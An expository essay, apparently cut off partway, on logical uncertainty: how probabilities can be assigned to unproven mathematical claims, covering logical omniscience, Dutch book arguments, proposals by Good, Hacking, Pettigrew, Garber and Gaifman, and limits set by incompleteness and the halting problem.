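# Assigning Probabilities to Unproven Mathematical Claims, and Whether It Can Be Done Efficiently

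## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical fact

The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but most people do not know the answer and, if they had to bet, would give the 7 about one chance in ten. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about a claim that definitions or axioms already make true or false, but that the reasoner has not worked out. Since about 1950, a small literature has grown around attempts to develop a theory of probability for it, like the one used for dice and weather. Mathematicians clearly have degrees of belief about famous conjectures as well as digits. It is much less clear whether any procedure could produce such degrees of belief and keep them reasonable, and how much computation it would need.

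*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but cannot predict its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is *empirical*. No amount of thought will tell her how the coin fell, so she has to look and then revise her probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not run it, her uncertainty is *logical*. There is nothing to look at, and thinking alone can and should change her mind.

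In practice, people treat uncertainty about a mathematical fact much like uncertainty about an empirical one. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, observes that someone who knows only that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd will spread her belief evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives 1/ln N as a reasonable guess at the probability that a large number N is prime when nobody has yet tried to divide it by anything. For a hundred-digit number, that is about one in 230. Both opinions are sensible, but the ordinary theory of probability does not allow them.

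### Logical omniscience

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms in a standard form:

1. Every logical truth has probability 1.
2. No proposition has a negative probability.
3. If logic rules out that A and B are both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They look harmless enough. But suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so by the third axiom P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). This sum cannot exceed 1, because "A or not-B" and its negation exclude each other and between them make up a logical truth. For the same reason P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Putting these together gives P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, or

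P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B.

Suppose someone is as certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms by a finite calculation, so she must be at least as sure of it as she is of the axioms, and give it probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, that also follows from the axioms, so she must give the denial probability 1 and the 7 probability 0. She cannot assign the 7 a probability of 1/10 in either case. Being certain of every logical consequence of what one is certain of is called *logical omniscience*. Probabilities are *coherent* when they obey the axioms of probability and give every theorem probability 1.

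Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it. Some doubt was reasonable even after Andrew Wiles first announced a proof, because that proof contained an error. Many Bayesians answer that omniscience is an ideal that people can only approach. Dogramaci replies that a theorist may ignore limits of time and memory to simplify the work, as a physicist ignores friction, but that this convenience is no reason to accept an absurd result as true. Someone who wants an actual procedure has a simpler worry, whether any program could meet the ideal, which logicians answered in the 1930s.

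### Proof, independence and halting

*Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. PA has a handful of axioms for addition, multiplication and the step from n to n + 1, and it also has induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can also check whether a given list is a proof. A program can therefore list all the theorems of PA by going through every finite list of formulas and outputting the last formula of each list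 that is a proof.

Listing the theorems does not always tell us whether a given sentence is one, because a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that if PA is consistent, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes, which logicians call *independent* of PA. Independence is always relative to some axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, people often mistake the theorem for one about truths that nobody can prove at all. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that every number sequence built by a certain simple recipe eventually reaches 0. Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods stronger than PA's, and Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that it is independent of PA.

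The *halting problem* is to write a program that decides, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No such program exists. Suppose one did, and call it H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Then someone could write a program D that takes a text p and runs H with p as both the program and the input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. Alan Turing's paper of 1936–37 contains the essential idea, though it treats closely related problems. Martin Davis gave the halting problem its name in the 1950s.

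No program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), because it could then decide which programs halt. If program p halts on input x, the record of its run is finite and PA can verify it line by line, so "p halts on x" is a theorem. If p does not halt on x, the sentence is false, and we make the mild assumption that PA proves no false sentences of this simple form. PA therefore proves "p halts on x" exactly when p halts on x. A coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to every theorem, and a further argument shows that no program can compute a coherent probability assignment over all the sentences of arithmetic.

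The *Busy Beaver function*, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measures how long one would have to wait before giving up on a program. It is defined for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of states. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols takes on a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually stop. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives BB(1) = 1 and BB(2) = 6. BB(5) is 47,176,870. *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that such results are difficult because one can show that a machine halts by running it, but showing that it never halts requires a mathematical reason, and there is no systematic method for finding such reasons.

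No computable function f satisfies f(n) ≥ BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by computing f(n) and running the machine for that many steps, because a machine that hadn't halted by then never would. Since a machine can begin by writing any input on its blank tape, this would solve the halting problem in general, which no algorithm can do. In fact, for every computable f, BB(n) exceeds f(n) once n is large enough, because n states are then enough to write n on the tape in binary, compute f(n), count up to it and halt, which takes more than f(n) steps. So no computable rule of the form "if it has run this long, it will run forever" is always right.

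### Truth, provability and bets

Open mathematical claims differ in what prevents a reasoner from knowing the answer. For the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7, the only obstacle is the length of the calculation. There are known methods for computing the digit, but nobody has the computing resources to finish. Whatever the digit is, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves it, because the record of the calculation can serve as a proof. The claim is therefore true exactly when PA proves it, and its probability is the probability that the calculation, if completed, would give a 7.

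Fermat's last theorem was in a different position in 1980. A proof from the usual axioms of set theory existed, in the sense that a search through all possible proofs would have found it, but nobody knew how long the search would take or whether it would end. For a conjecture in this position, the probability that it is true can differ from the probability that it is provable. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic (PA) refutes the conjecture by a finite check. If it is true, PA may or may not prove it. Assuming that PA proves nothing false, the probability that the conjecture is true is therefore the probability that PA proves it plus the probability that it is true but independent of PA. A mathematician can consistently assign 99% to the conjecture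 and 80% to the existence of a proof in PA.

Independent sentences are the difficult case. For some, independence settles whether they are true. If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, then it is true, since PA would refute it if it were false, and the same goes for "this program never halts". The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is different. No finite check could confirm or refute it, so a proof of its independence would not by itself show whether it is true. Moving to stronger axioms does not remove the problem. The value of BB(748) is a definite whole number, yet it is independent of ZFC, the system of set theory that is more than enough for ordinary mathematics. Aaronson reports this result of Stefan O'Rear's, and Johannes Riebel's careful write-up of it, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*.

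The probability of an independent sentence is most naturally read as the probability that it is true in the natural numbers. It can't be the probability that the sentence has a proof, which is 0 for anyone who knows that the sentence is independent. Truth is harder to define than provability, however, because a formula in the language of arithmetic can pick out exactly the provable sentences, but by a theorem of Tarski's, none can pick out exactly the true ones. Yuan describes another reading, in which coherent probabilities express uncertainty about which *model* of PA (a structure that satisfies its axioms) is the real system of natural numbers. This reading explains uncertainty about independent sentences, which hold in some models and fail in others, but not about the digits of π, on which all the models agree. It can also depart from truth, because some models contain extra, infinitely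 large "numbers". If Goldbach's conjecture is true but independent, it fails in some of these models, and a coherent reasoner may give it a probability below 1 for that reason alone.

MacFie takes degrees of belief to be the odds at which a person would bet. A bet settled by proof or refutation has no defined outcome if the sentence is independent, so he confines his theory to problems that some algorithm can decide. This is a serious limitation because it excludes the halting problem, but it ensures that every forecast has a result to be checked against.

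### What "tractable" can mean

A method of assigning probabilities may be intractable in several senses. The weakest requirement is that the probabilities be *definable in arithmetic*, meaning that some arithmetical formula is true of exactly the right pairs of sentence and probability, whether or not any program can find them. For example, whether a program halts on every input is definable in arithmetic, but no program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in every case.

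A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. For example, whether a program halts on a given input is limit-computable. One can start by guessing that it runs forever, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but as long as the program keeps running, this procedure never shows whether it will stop later. A probability is *computable*, which is a stricter requirement, if a program can take the sentence and a margin of error, stop, and output a value within that margin. Garrabrant and colleagues regard computability as the least that a practical method needs. The probabilities their own method assigns on any given day are computable, but the probabilities it approaches over infinite time are only limit-computable.

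A computable question may still take longer than the age of the universe to answer. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if there are constants c and k such that it takes at most c·nᵏ steps on every input of length n. Doubling n multiplies n² by four but squares 2ⁿ. Here n is the length of the input as written. To ask for the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰, we need only 101 digits to write the position, but a program that works through the expansion digit by digit needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ steps to reach it, so its running time is exponential in the length of the input. Similarly, we can find out whether a program halts within t steps by running it, but no polynomial-time algorithm decides this for all programs when t is written in decimal.

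The Cobham–Edmonds thesis equates polynomial time with feasibility, and MacFie adopts it as one way to limit computing time. This is only a convention, since an algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless. Being usable in practice is a further requirement that depends on real machines and deadlines, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their computable algorithm does not meet it.

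None of these demands can be applied to a single question alone. For any claim with a definite truth value, either a tiny program that prints 1 or one that prints 0 gives the correct answer, but nobody knows which. MacFie concludes that a theory has to judge a method on a whole class of questions. A probability of one tenth for the 87,653rd digit is a good answer because the same policy, applied to many digits, does as well as the reasoner's resources allow.

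The concept of *pseudorandomness* makes this precise. A sequence is pseudorandom if a definite rule produces it but no test of a stated computing power can distinguish it from a random one. The standard example is a generator that stretches a short random seed of n bits into a much longer string. It is pseudorandom against polynomial-time tests if every such test accepts its output about as often as it accepts truly random strings, and the difference shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ seeds, find the one that fits and predict the next bit almost with certainty, but an observer limited to polynomial time can't do noticeably better than even odds. Cryptography relies on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist.

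The digits of π have no seed, so they need a different test. They pass if, for every polynomial-time rule that selects infinitely many positions in the expansion, 7 turns up at a tenth of those positions in the long run. No one has proved that π passes, or even that each digit appears equally often, which is a much weaker property. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore claim only that if the late digits are hard to predict, a good reasoner with limited time should come to give each value a probability of about 10%. How hard a digit is to predict depends on the reasoner's computing power as well as on π, so the probability does too. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit in a moment, and anyone who has seen the result no longer has reason to give each value 10%.

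## Relaxing the rules of probability, from 1950

The usual argument for the axioms of probability is the *Dutch book argument*, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a degree of belief as a price. Suppose a ticket pays 100 cents if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents. If she gives 0.6 to a certain digit of π being odd and also 0.6 to its being even, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each, for 120 cents in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets like this, each acceptable on its own but together certain to lose, is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that a person can be offered a Dutch book exactly when her probabilities violate the axioms.

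That bookmaker did not need to know anything about π. Suppose the reasoner now corrects her probabilities and gives each of the ten possible values of the 87,653rd digit a probability of 0.1, so that a ticket on 7 costs 10 cents. The bookmaker runs a program that computes the digit. If it is not a 7, he sells her the ticket and she loses 10 cents. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her for 10 cents, she has to pay out 100, and she loses 90. Because the digit could not have been different, she loses in every possible state of the world, just as she did when she lost 20 cents. She is safe only at the prices of a logically omniscient reasoner, 100 cents or 0, and she would have to compute the digit herself to find out which is right.

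This conclusion is strange. A bookmaker who has already seen a coin land can also take money from anyone who offers even odds on it, yet nobody concludes that even odds were irrational. The cases differ only because both outcomes of the coin toss count as possible in the argument, while only one value of the digit does. Most repairs since 1950 let more things count as possible. Another approach is to restrict the bookmaker, as Garrabrant and colleagues later did by allowing only betting strategies that run in polynomial time.

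### The price of thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good allowed degrees of belief to change through thought alone in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He later called these changing degrees of belief *evolving*, or *dynamic*, probabilities and illustrated them with chess. The rules and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, but a player's confidence that White can do so rises and falls as she analyses different lines of play.

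L. J. Savage, who had done much to make personal probability respectable among statisticians, put the objection most sharply in 1967. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not show it. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) restates his challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing.

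To meet the challenge, a theory must allow the reasoner to give the digit a probability of 10%. It must also explain where the 10% comes from and when she should stop guessing and start calculating.

### What the reasoner has not ruled out

In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with *personal* possibility. Something is possible for a person if she has not yet ruled it out. She has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows it is one, and a bookmaker has a Dutch book against her only if she loses in every case she has not ruled out. The reasoner who has not computed the digit of π still has ten possible cases, and her 10-cent ticket on 7 pays in one of them.

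Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this proposal most fully. He asks which worlds should matter when we call a choice irrational because some alternative is better in all of them. If only the actual world mattered, every lost bet would be irrational. We resist that conclusion because rationality means doing one's best with limited resources and from a limited point of view. Pettigrew argues that the same reason counts against using the set of logically possible worlds, because a person may not have had time to distinguish them from the impossible ones. He concludes that the right set contains exactly the worlds that her experience and reasoning have not ruled out, some of which may be logically impossible.

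For practical purposes a world here is a way of marking each sentence she has an opinion about as true or false. Pettigrew takes three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the reasoner has not noticed. There are eight ways of marking them, all eight are open, and no assignment of probabilities to the three sentences exposes her to a Dutch book. When she sees what C amounts to, four worlds drop out, and her probabilities must now satisfy

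P(A) ≤ P(C), P(B) ≤ P(C) and P(C) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, she rules out another world, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B). The ordinary axioms thus apply more fully as she works out more of the logic. Pettigrew shows that a second defence of the axioms, the *accuracy* argument, weakens in the same way. According to this argument, a set of probabilities is irrational if some other set is closer to the truth in every possible world. When the worlds are the personally possible ones, a reasoner is irrational by this argument too only if she ignores what she has already worked out.

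This account constrains how her probabilities fit together but doesn't set their starting values, so nothing fixes her number for C before she notices the connection. Likewise, a reasoner with ten open cases for the digit of π may give 7 a probability of 0.1, 0.9 or 0, as long as the ten numbers add up to 1.

Her starting probabilities also don't always determine what her later ones should be. Under Pettigrew's rule for learning, *superconditioning*, she should behave as if she had spread weights over the open worlds, removed the worlds she has ruled out and scaled up the weights on the rest. Suppose she gives A, B and C a probability of ½ each while all eight worlds are open, and then discovers that C is "A or B". Equal weights on all eight worlds would match her starting probabilities, and her probability for C would then rise to ¾. Putting half the weight on the world where all three are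 true and half on the world where all three are false would also match them, but then none of her probabilities would change.

Critics have doubted whether the relaxed rule demands anything. Dogramaci objects that any proposition could be false in somebody's open worlds, so there is no proposition that everybody must be certain of. Pettigrew grants this but denies that it makes the rule empty. He has proved many times that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", so he must be certain of it, even if a beginner need not be. Another worry is that the rule still requires omniscience about one's own open worlds, since a claim could be true in all the worlds a person has left without her realising it. Pettigrew replies that she can't eliminate every world in which a claim is false and fail to notice. This is plausible only if we are strict about what counts as eliminating a world. Someone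 who accepted p on Monday and "if p then q" on Tuesday may not yet have put them together, and we must then say that a world where both hold and q fails is still open for her. The account permits this, but it leaves all the deduction to the process that eliminates worlds. Pettigrew acknowledges this and sets that process aside as a separate problem.

Thirty sentences with no known connections have more than a billion open worlds, and each additional sentence doubles the number. A program that tracked these worlds one at a time would soon have too many to handle.

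### Learning that one thing implies another

The best-known relaxation of the rules came out of a puzzle about physics. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation on the ground that it explained a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, observed in 1980 that Bayes' theorem seems to leave no room for such an argument. For a theory T and evidence e,

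P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e).

If the evidence e is already known, P(e) is 1, and so is P(e given T). Bayes' theorem then gives P(T given e) = P(T), so e does not raise the probability of the theory T. This is called the *problem of old evidence*.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traced the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein already knew how Mercury moves, and in 1915 he learned that his equations implied it. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this, and taken it into account in his opinion of the equations, as soon as he wrote them down. If Garber is right, the assumption does harm outside mathematics too, because it undermines the theory of empirical learning.

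Garber considered and rejected an obvious remedy, in which the physicist waits until he finds that the hypothesis h implies e, then sets P(e given h) to 1 and adjusts his other probabilities to fit. In the case of Mercury, e is already known, so P(e given h) is already 1 and the discovery would change nothing. Even where e is not yet known, the physicist could make his probabilities consistent by raising the probability of h, lowering it or leaving it alone, and the remedy gives no rule for choosing among these.

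Garber's own solution was to shrink the language. A scientist with a particular problem needs only a few sentences, and Garber compared the resulting theory to a pocket calculator rather than a robot that does all of science. Suppose the language contains h, e and a third sentence, "h implies e", which Garber treats as a single unanalysed unit like "it is raining". Any way of marking the three as true or false then counts as a possible state of the world. "h implies e" is false in some of these states even if it is a logical truth, so a person can give it a probability of 0.4 without exposing herself to a Dutch book. The ordinary axioms still apply to "and", "or" and "not", and when she finds the proof, she updates on "h implies e" as she would on any other evidence.

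A sentence without structure could mean anything, so Garber added one condition to give it some of the character of implication:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

This condition means that someone who supposes both A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. He then proved that the condition barely restricts the reasoner, because some assignment satisfies it and gives every sentence of the form "A implies B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

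The discovery about Mercury can now raise the probability of Einstein's theory. Suppose that e is certain, that h has a probability of 0.3 and "h implies e" of 0.4, and that the probability of both together is 0.2. When the physicist finds the proof, his probability for h rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. But if he had begun with 0.08 for both together and kept the other numbers, Garber's condition would still hold, and the same discovery would lower h from 0.3 to 0.2. Garber's theory allows old evidence to count in favour of a hypothesis but gives no reason why it should. Whether it does depends on the probability the physicist gave to "h and h implies e" before he found the proof, and Garber lets him choose that number.

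Garber's theorem also gives a reasoner suspiciously wide freedom, even to doubt whether A implies A. The added condition still holds if we read "A implies B" as "A and B are both true", which is not implication. Garber concedes that the condition does not guarantee that the relation is implication.

Ellery Eells, writing in 1990, thought the general strategy was sound but argued that the problem has several versions, depending on when the theory, the evidence and the link between them became known. Garber's remedy works for the day Einstein discovered that his theory implied the orbit. A year later Einstein was certain of both the orbit and the implication, so neither could raise his confidence in the theory, but the orbit was still evidence for it. Garber had recognized this version and hoped to deal with it by asking how the evidence would have affected confidence in the theory if the evidence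 had not been known. He admitted that someone would then have to say how probable the evidence, and everything else, would have been in that case, which is the same number that was missing before.

Later authors tried to state conditions under which the discovery must raise the probability of the theory. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, did so in 2015 for cases in which the theory explains the old evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, denies that any approach of Garber's type can solve the problem. In his view the classical theory already had a straightforward answer, so the puzzle never called for a non-classical one. If Howson is right, physics offers no special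 reason to give up omniscience, although the digit of π still does.

### Only the deductions one can afford

Haim Gaifman defined probability measures on the sentences of a logical language in 1964, and in 2004 he proposed a version for reasoners with limited abilities. It assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences and requires those probabilities to respect only the deductions that the reasoner can carry out within the set. Unlike Garber's approach, it leaves the structure of an implication visible.

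Suppose a set contains the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", together with the statement that exactly one of them is true. The reasoner can easily deduce that the ten probabilities must add up to 1. She can't deduce which sentence is true, because the calculation runs through thousands of intermediate results and none of them is in the set. As she adds those results and the steps that connect them, she can deduce more, and once the set contains the whole calculation, she has to give one digit a probability of 1 and the others 0. A larger set moves her from ignorance toward omniscience but requires more computation. This makes Gaifman's proposal the closest of the early ones to a theory of limited computation.

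It is also the one for which we can most easily say what a program could do. If the set is finite and the permitted deductions are explicit, a program can list every way of marking the sentences true or false, discard those that a permitted deduction excludes, and check whether a proposed assignment is a weighted average of the rest. It can also output an assignment that passes. With k sentences, however, the program may have to go through 2ᵏ markings. The output also need not be sensible, because an assignment that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 passes as easily as one that treats the digits alike. A sensible person would treat the digits equally because she knows of nothing that favours one over another, but that judgement of symmetry comes from outside the rules.

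### Measuring the damage

We might also keep the rules, accept that the limited reasoner breaks them, and measure how badly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, statisticians and philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, had developed measures of incoherence by 1999. They applied them to logic and mathematics in a 2012 paper and returned to the idea in 2019. The *rate of incoherence* is the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by some measure of the size of the bets, so that doubling every bet leaves the rate unchanged. One of several ways to measure size is simply to add up what the two sides put at risk.

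The reasoner who priced "odd" and "even" at 60 cents each lost 20 cents for certain. Each ticket puts 100 cents at risk, 60 of hers and 40 of the bookmaker's, so her rate of loss on the two tickets is 20/200, or 10%. A bookmaker who does not know the digit cannot do better against her with any combination of bets. If the bookmaker does know the digit, the reasoner who prices all ten values at 10 cents loses at a rate of 90%, because he buys the ticket on the correct value for 10 cents and she pays out 100. If she could establish with little computation that the digit is odd, and raised her price for each odd value to 20 cents, the rate would fall to 80%. It reaches zero when she has computed the digit.

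The measure thus reflects partial progress, which the plain distinction between coherent and incoherent cannot do. It is much less helpful for choosing a number. With size measured this way, a reasoner who prices each of the ten values at 50 cents has a rate of only 50%, although her prices add up to five dollars for a set of tickets that will pay one dollar. By this standard she does better than someone who sensibly asks 10 cents for each. A reasoner also can't work out her own rate against the well-informed bookmaker until she knows the digit, and by then she no longer needs the rate.

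Seidenfeld and colleagues compare their proposal with two existing replies to Savage. One gives up the requirement that the claims with probabilities be closed under all the usual logical operations, and Gaifman's limited sets are of this kind. The other uses Good's *statistician's stooge*, an imaginary assistant who knows more than he passes on. Applied to π, the stooge might pick a position at random from a long stretch of the expansion and report only that he has picked one. What digit is there is then an ordinary empirical uncertainty, and if a tenth of the digits in that stretch are 7s, the right probability of a 7 is 0.1. A frequency in a class of similar questions therefore fixes the number. But the reasoner in the original problem knows that the question concerns position 87,653. To use the stooge's answer, she has to ignore this, which violates the principle that one should reason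 from all of one's evidence. She also has to choose the class, and it is far less obvious which claims are similar for most mathematical claims than for a digit.

### When to stop guessing

A theorem that Good published in 1967, the year of Savage's complaint, directly answers Savage's question about the cost of thinking. If someone can get free information before making a decision, she should expect, by her present probabilities, to choose at least as well with it as without it. Hacking noticed at once that this bears on logical ignorance, and Pettigrew extends it to information that has a cost. If the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the reasoning, she ought to do the reasoning, and we may criticise her if she does not.

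Suppose she wins 100 cents if she names the 87,653rd digit of π correctly. If she assigns each possible digit a probability of 0.1, a guess is worth 10 cents and a computed answer is worth 100. She should therefore run the computation if it costs less than 90 cents and guess if it costs more, which agrees with common sense in Savage's example. The theorem also explains why omniscience looked like an ideal. Deduction is free for a being with unlimited memory and speed, so it has no reason to remain ignorant of logic, although it may still have to pay to find out how a coin fell.

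The quality of the advice depends on the probability used. A reasoner can give the value 7 a probability of 0.99 for no reason without breaking any of the relaxed rules, as long as the probabilities of the other nine values add up to 0.01. She then expects 99 cents from guessing and 100 cents from doing the computation, so she will pay at most one cent to check.

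## Probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, from 1964

Gaifman's 2004 proposal keeps the work finite by limiting the set of sentences. Logicians had long been working on the more ambitious problem of keeping the ordinary axioms while giving a probability to every sentence in the language of arithmetic. A single such assignment would cover Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and every claim that some program halts.

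The philosopher Hilary Putnam set out in 1956 what such a theory should achieve. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) identifies two demands in his work. The language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it must at least contain arithmetic. The probabilities must also be accessible, because Putnam thought of a system of inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns from data. The paper treats computability as the ideal form of access and definability in arithmetic as the minimum, and shows that the two demands conflict.

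### Gaifman's condition

The ordinary axioms relate the probability of "A or B" to the probabilities of A and B, but they deal with only finitely many sentences at a time. "Some number has property F" amounts to an infinite list of alternatives: 0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it, and so on. In 1964 Gaifman proposed an extra condition for such sentences:

P(some x has F) = the limit of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)) as n grows.

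"Every x has F" is the negation of "some x lacks F", so its probability must likewise be the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows.

Without this condition, a reasoner can be certain of every instance of a general claim that she can name and still reject the claim. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes a structure that contains the ordinary numbers and some extra, infinitely large ones. F holds for every ordinary number but fails for one of the extra ones. A reasoner who is sure that this structure is the right one gives probability 1 to F(0), F(1), F(2) and every other instance she can name, but probability 0 to "every x has F", and checking more instances could never change her mind.

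Gaifman and Marc Snir built a detailed theory on the condition in 1982. Their language contained arithmetic together with empirical terms, such as "the nth ball is white". They were interested in the empirical facts and used mathematics to help describe them, so they gave every truth of arithmetic probability 1. Mercier and colleagues prove that any P that obeys Gaifman's condition and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1 must also give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

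The proof goes by induction on the number of *quantifiers*, the phrases "for every x" and "for some x". Any sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent to one with all its unrestricted quantifiers at the front, followed by a statement that a finite calculation can check.

1. If there are no quantifiers at the front, PA proves the sentence or refutes it by carrying out the calculation, so its probability is already 1 or 0, as it should be.
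2. Suppose the result holds for sentences with k quantifiers, and consider "some x has F", where F(0), F(1) and so on have k quantifiers each. If the sentence is true, some number m has F, and P(F(m)) = 1. Every disjunction long enough to include F(m) then has probability 1, and so does the limit. If the sentence is false, each F(i) has probability 0. The probability of a finite disjunction is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts, which is 0, so the limit is 0 too.
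3. "Every x has F" is the negation of "some x lacks F", which step 2 covers.

The condition therefore rules out uncertainty about mathematics, and a reasoner who obeyed it would already know whether there are infinitely many twin primes. It also means that no arithmetical formula can define the probabilities. If one defined P, then "P(A) = 1" would define truth, and Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula does. Given a formula for truth, one could use Gödel's numbering of sentences to construct a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", so L would be true exactly if it were not true, which is a contradiction.

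Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed a way around it. In their framework, the probabilities of simple empirical sentences without quantifiers, such as "ball 50 is white and ball 51 is not", determine all the others. They therefore called an assignment definable if a formula defines it on those simple sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences use nothing from arithmetic except the names of the numbers. Defining probabilities only on these sentences may be enough for studying the balls, but it leaves out mathematical conjectures.

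Giving up Gaifman's condition is also harder than it looks. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from the ordinary axioms if "logically possible" means "true in some structure that contains only the ordinary numbers". To avoid the condition, one has to allow structures with extra numbers and require certainty only about what PA proves.

### Coherence without the condition

What remains is ordinary coherence, and some limit-computable assignments have it.

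The construction goes back to the logician Adolf Lindenbaum. It starts with the axioms of PA and goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. It adds each sentence unless PA and the sentences added so far refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a *complete consistent extension* of PA, a set that contains every theorem of PA, contains either A or not-A for every sentence A, and has no contradictions. Every sentence in the set gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets probability 0.

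No program can carry out these steps exactly, because it would have to establish that a search for a refutation will never succeed. But a program can make guesses that converge to the right answers. On day t it goes down the list and looks for refutations only among proofs of at most t symbols. If it later finds a refutation of a sentence it had accepted, it switches to the negation and reconsiders everything further down. The decision about A₁ changes at most once. The decision about A₂ changes at most once before that and at most once after it, so the first two decisions change at most three times between them, and the first n at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. However, there is no way to tell whether the last change has already happened.

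Probabilities of 0 and 1 express no uncertainty, but we can get intermediate probabilities by averaging assignments. Goodstein's theorem is independent of PA, so we can run the construction once from PA plus the theorem and once from PA plus its negation, then combine the two assignments with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem then has a probability of 0.9, and the mixture remains coherent and limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues build mixtures of this kind to show that such assignments can learn from evidence. Averaging doesn't change the probabilities of claims about the digits of π, because PA settles each digit. Only the program's early guesses about them can be uncertain.

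Mercier and colleagues do not think limit-computable probabilities satisfy Putnam. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to work only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks with more data. No such rate is available for limit-computable probabilities, so the guess after a billion steps may be no closer to the limit than the first one.

### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

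Perhaps a cleverer coherent assignment is computable. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, but this does not immediately rule out a program that computes the probabilities, because such a program would not obviously decide which sentences are theorems. An independent sentence may also have probability 1, and a program that computes probabilities to within a margin of error cannot distinguish 1 from a number just below it.

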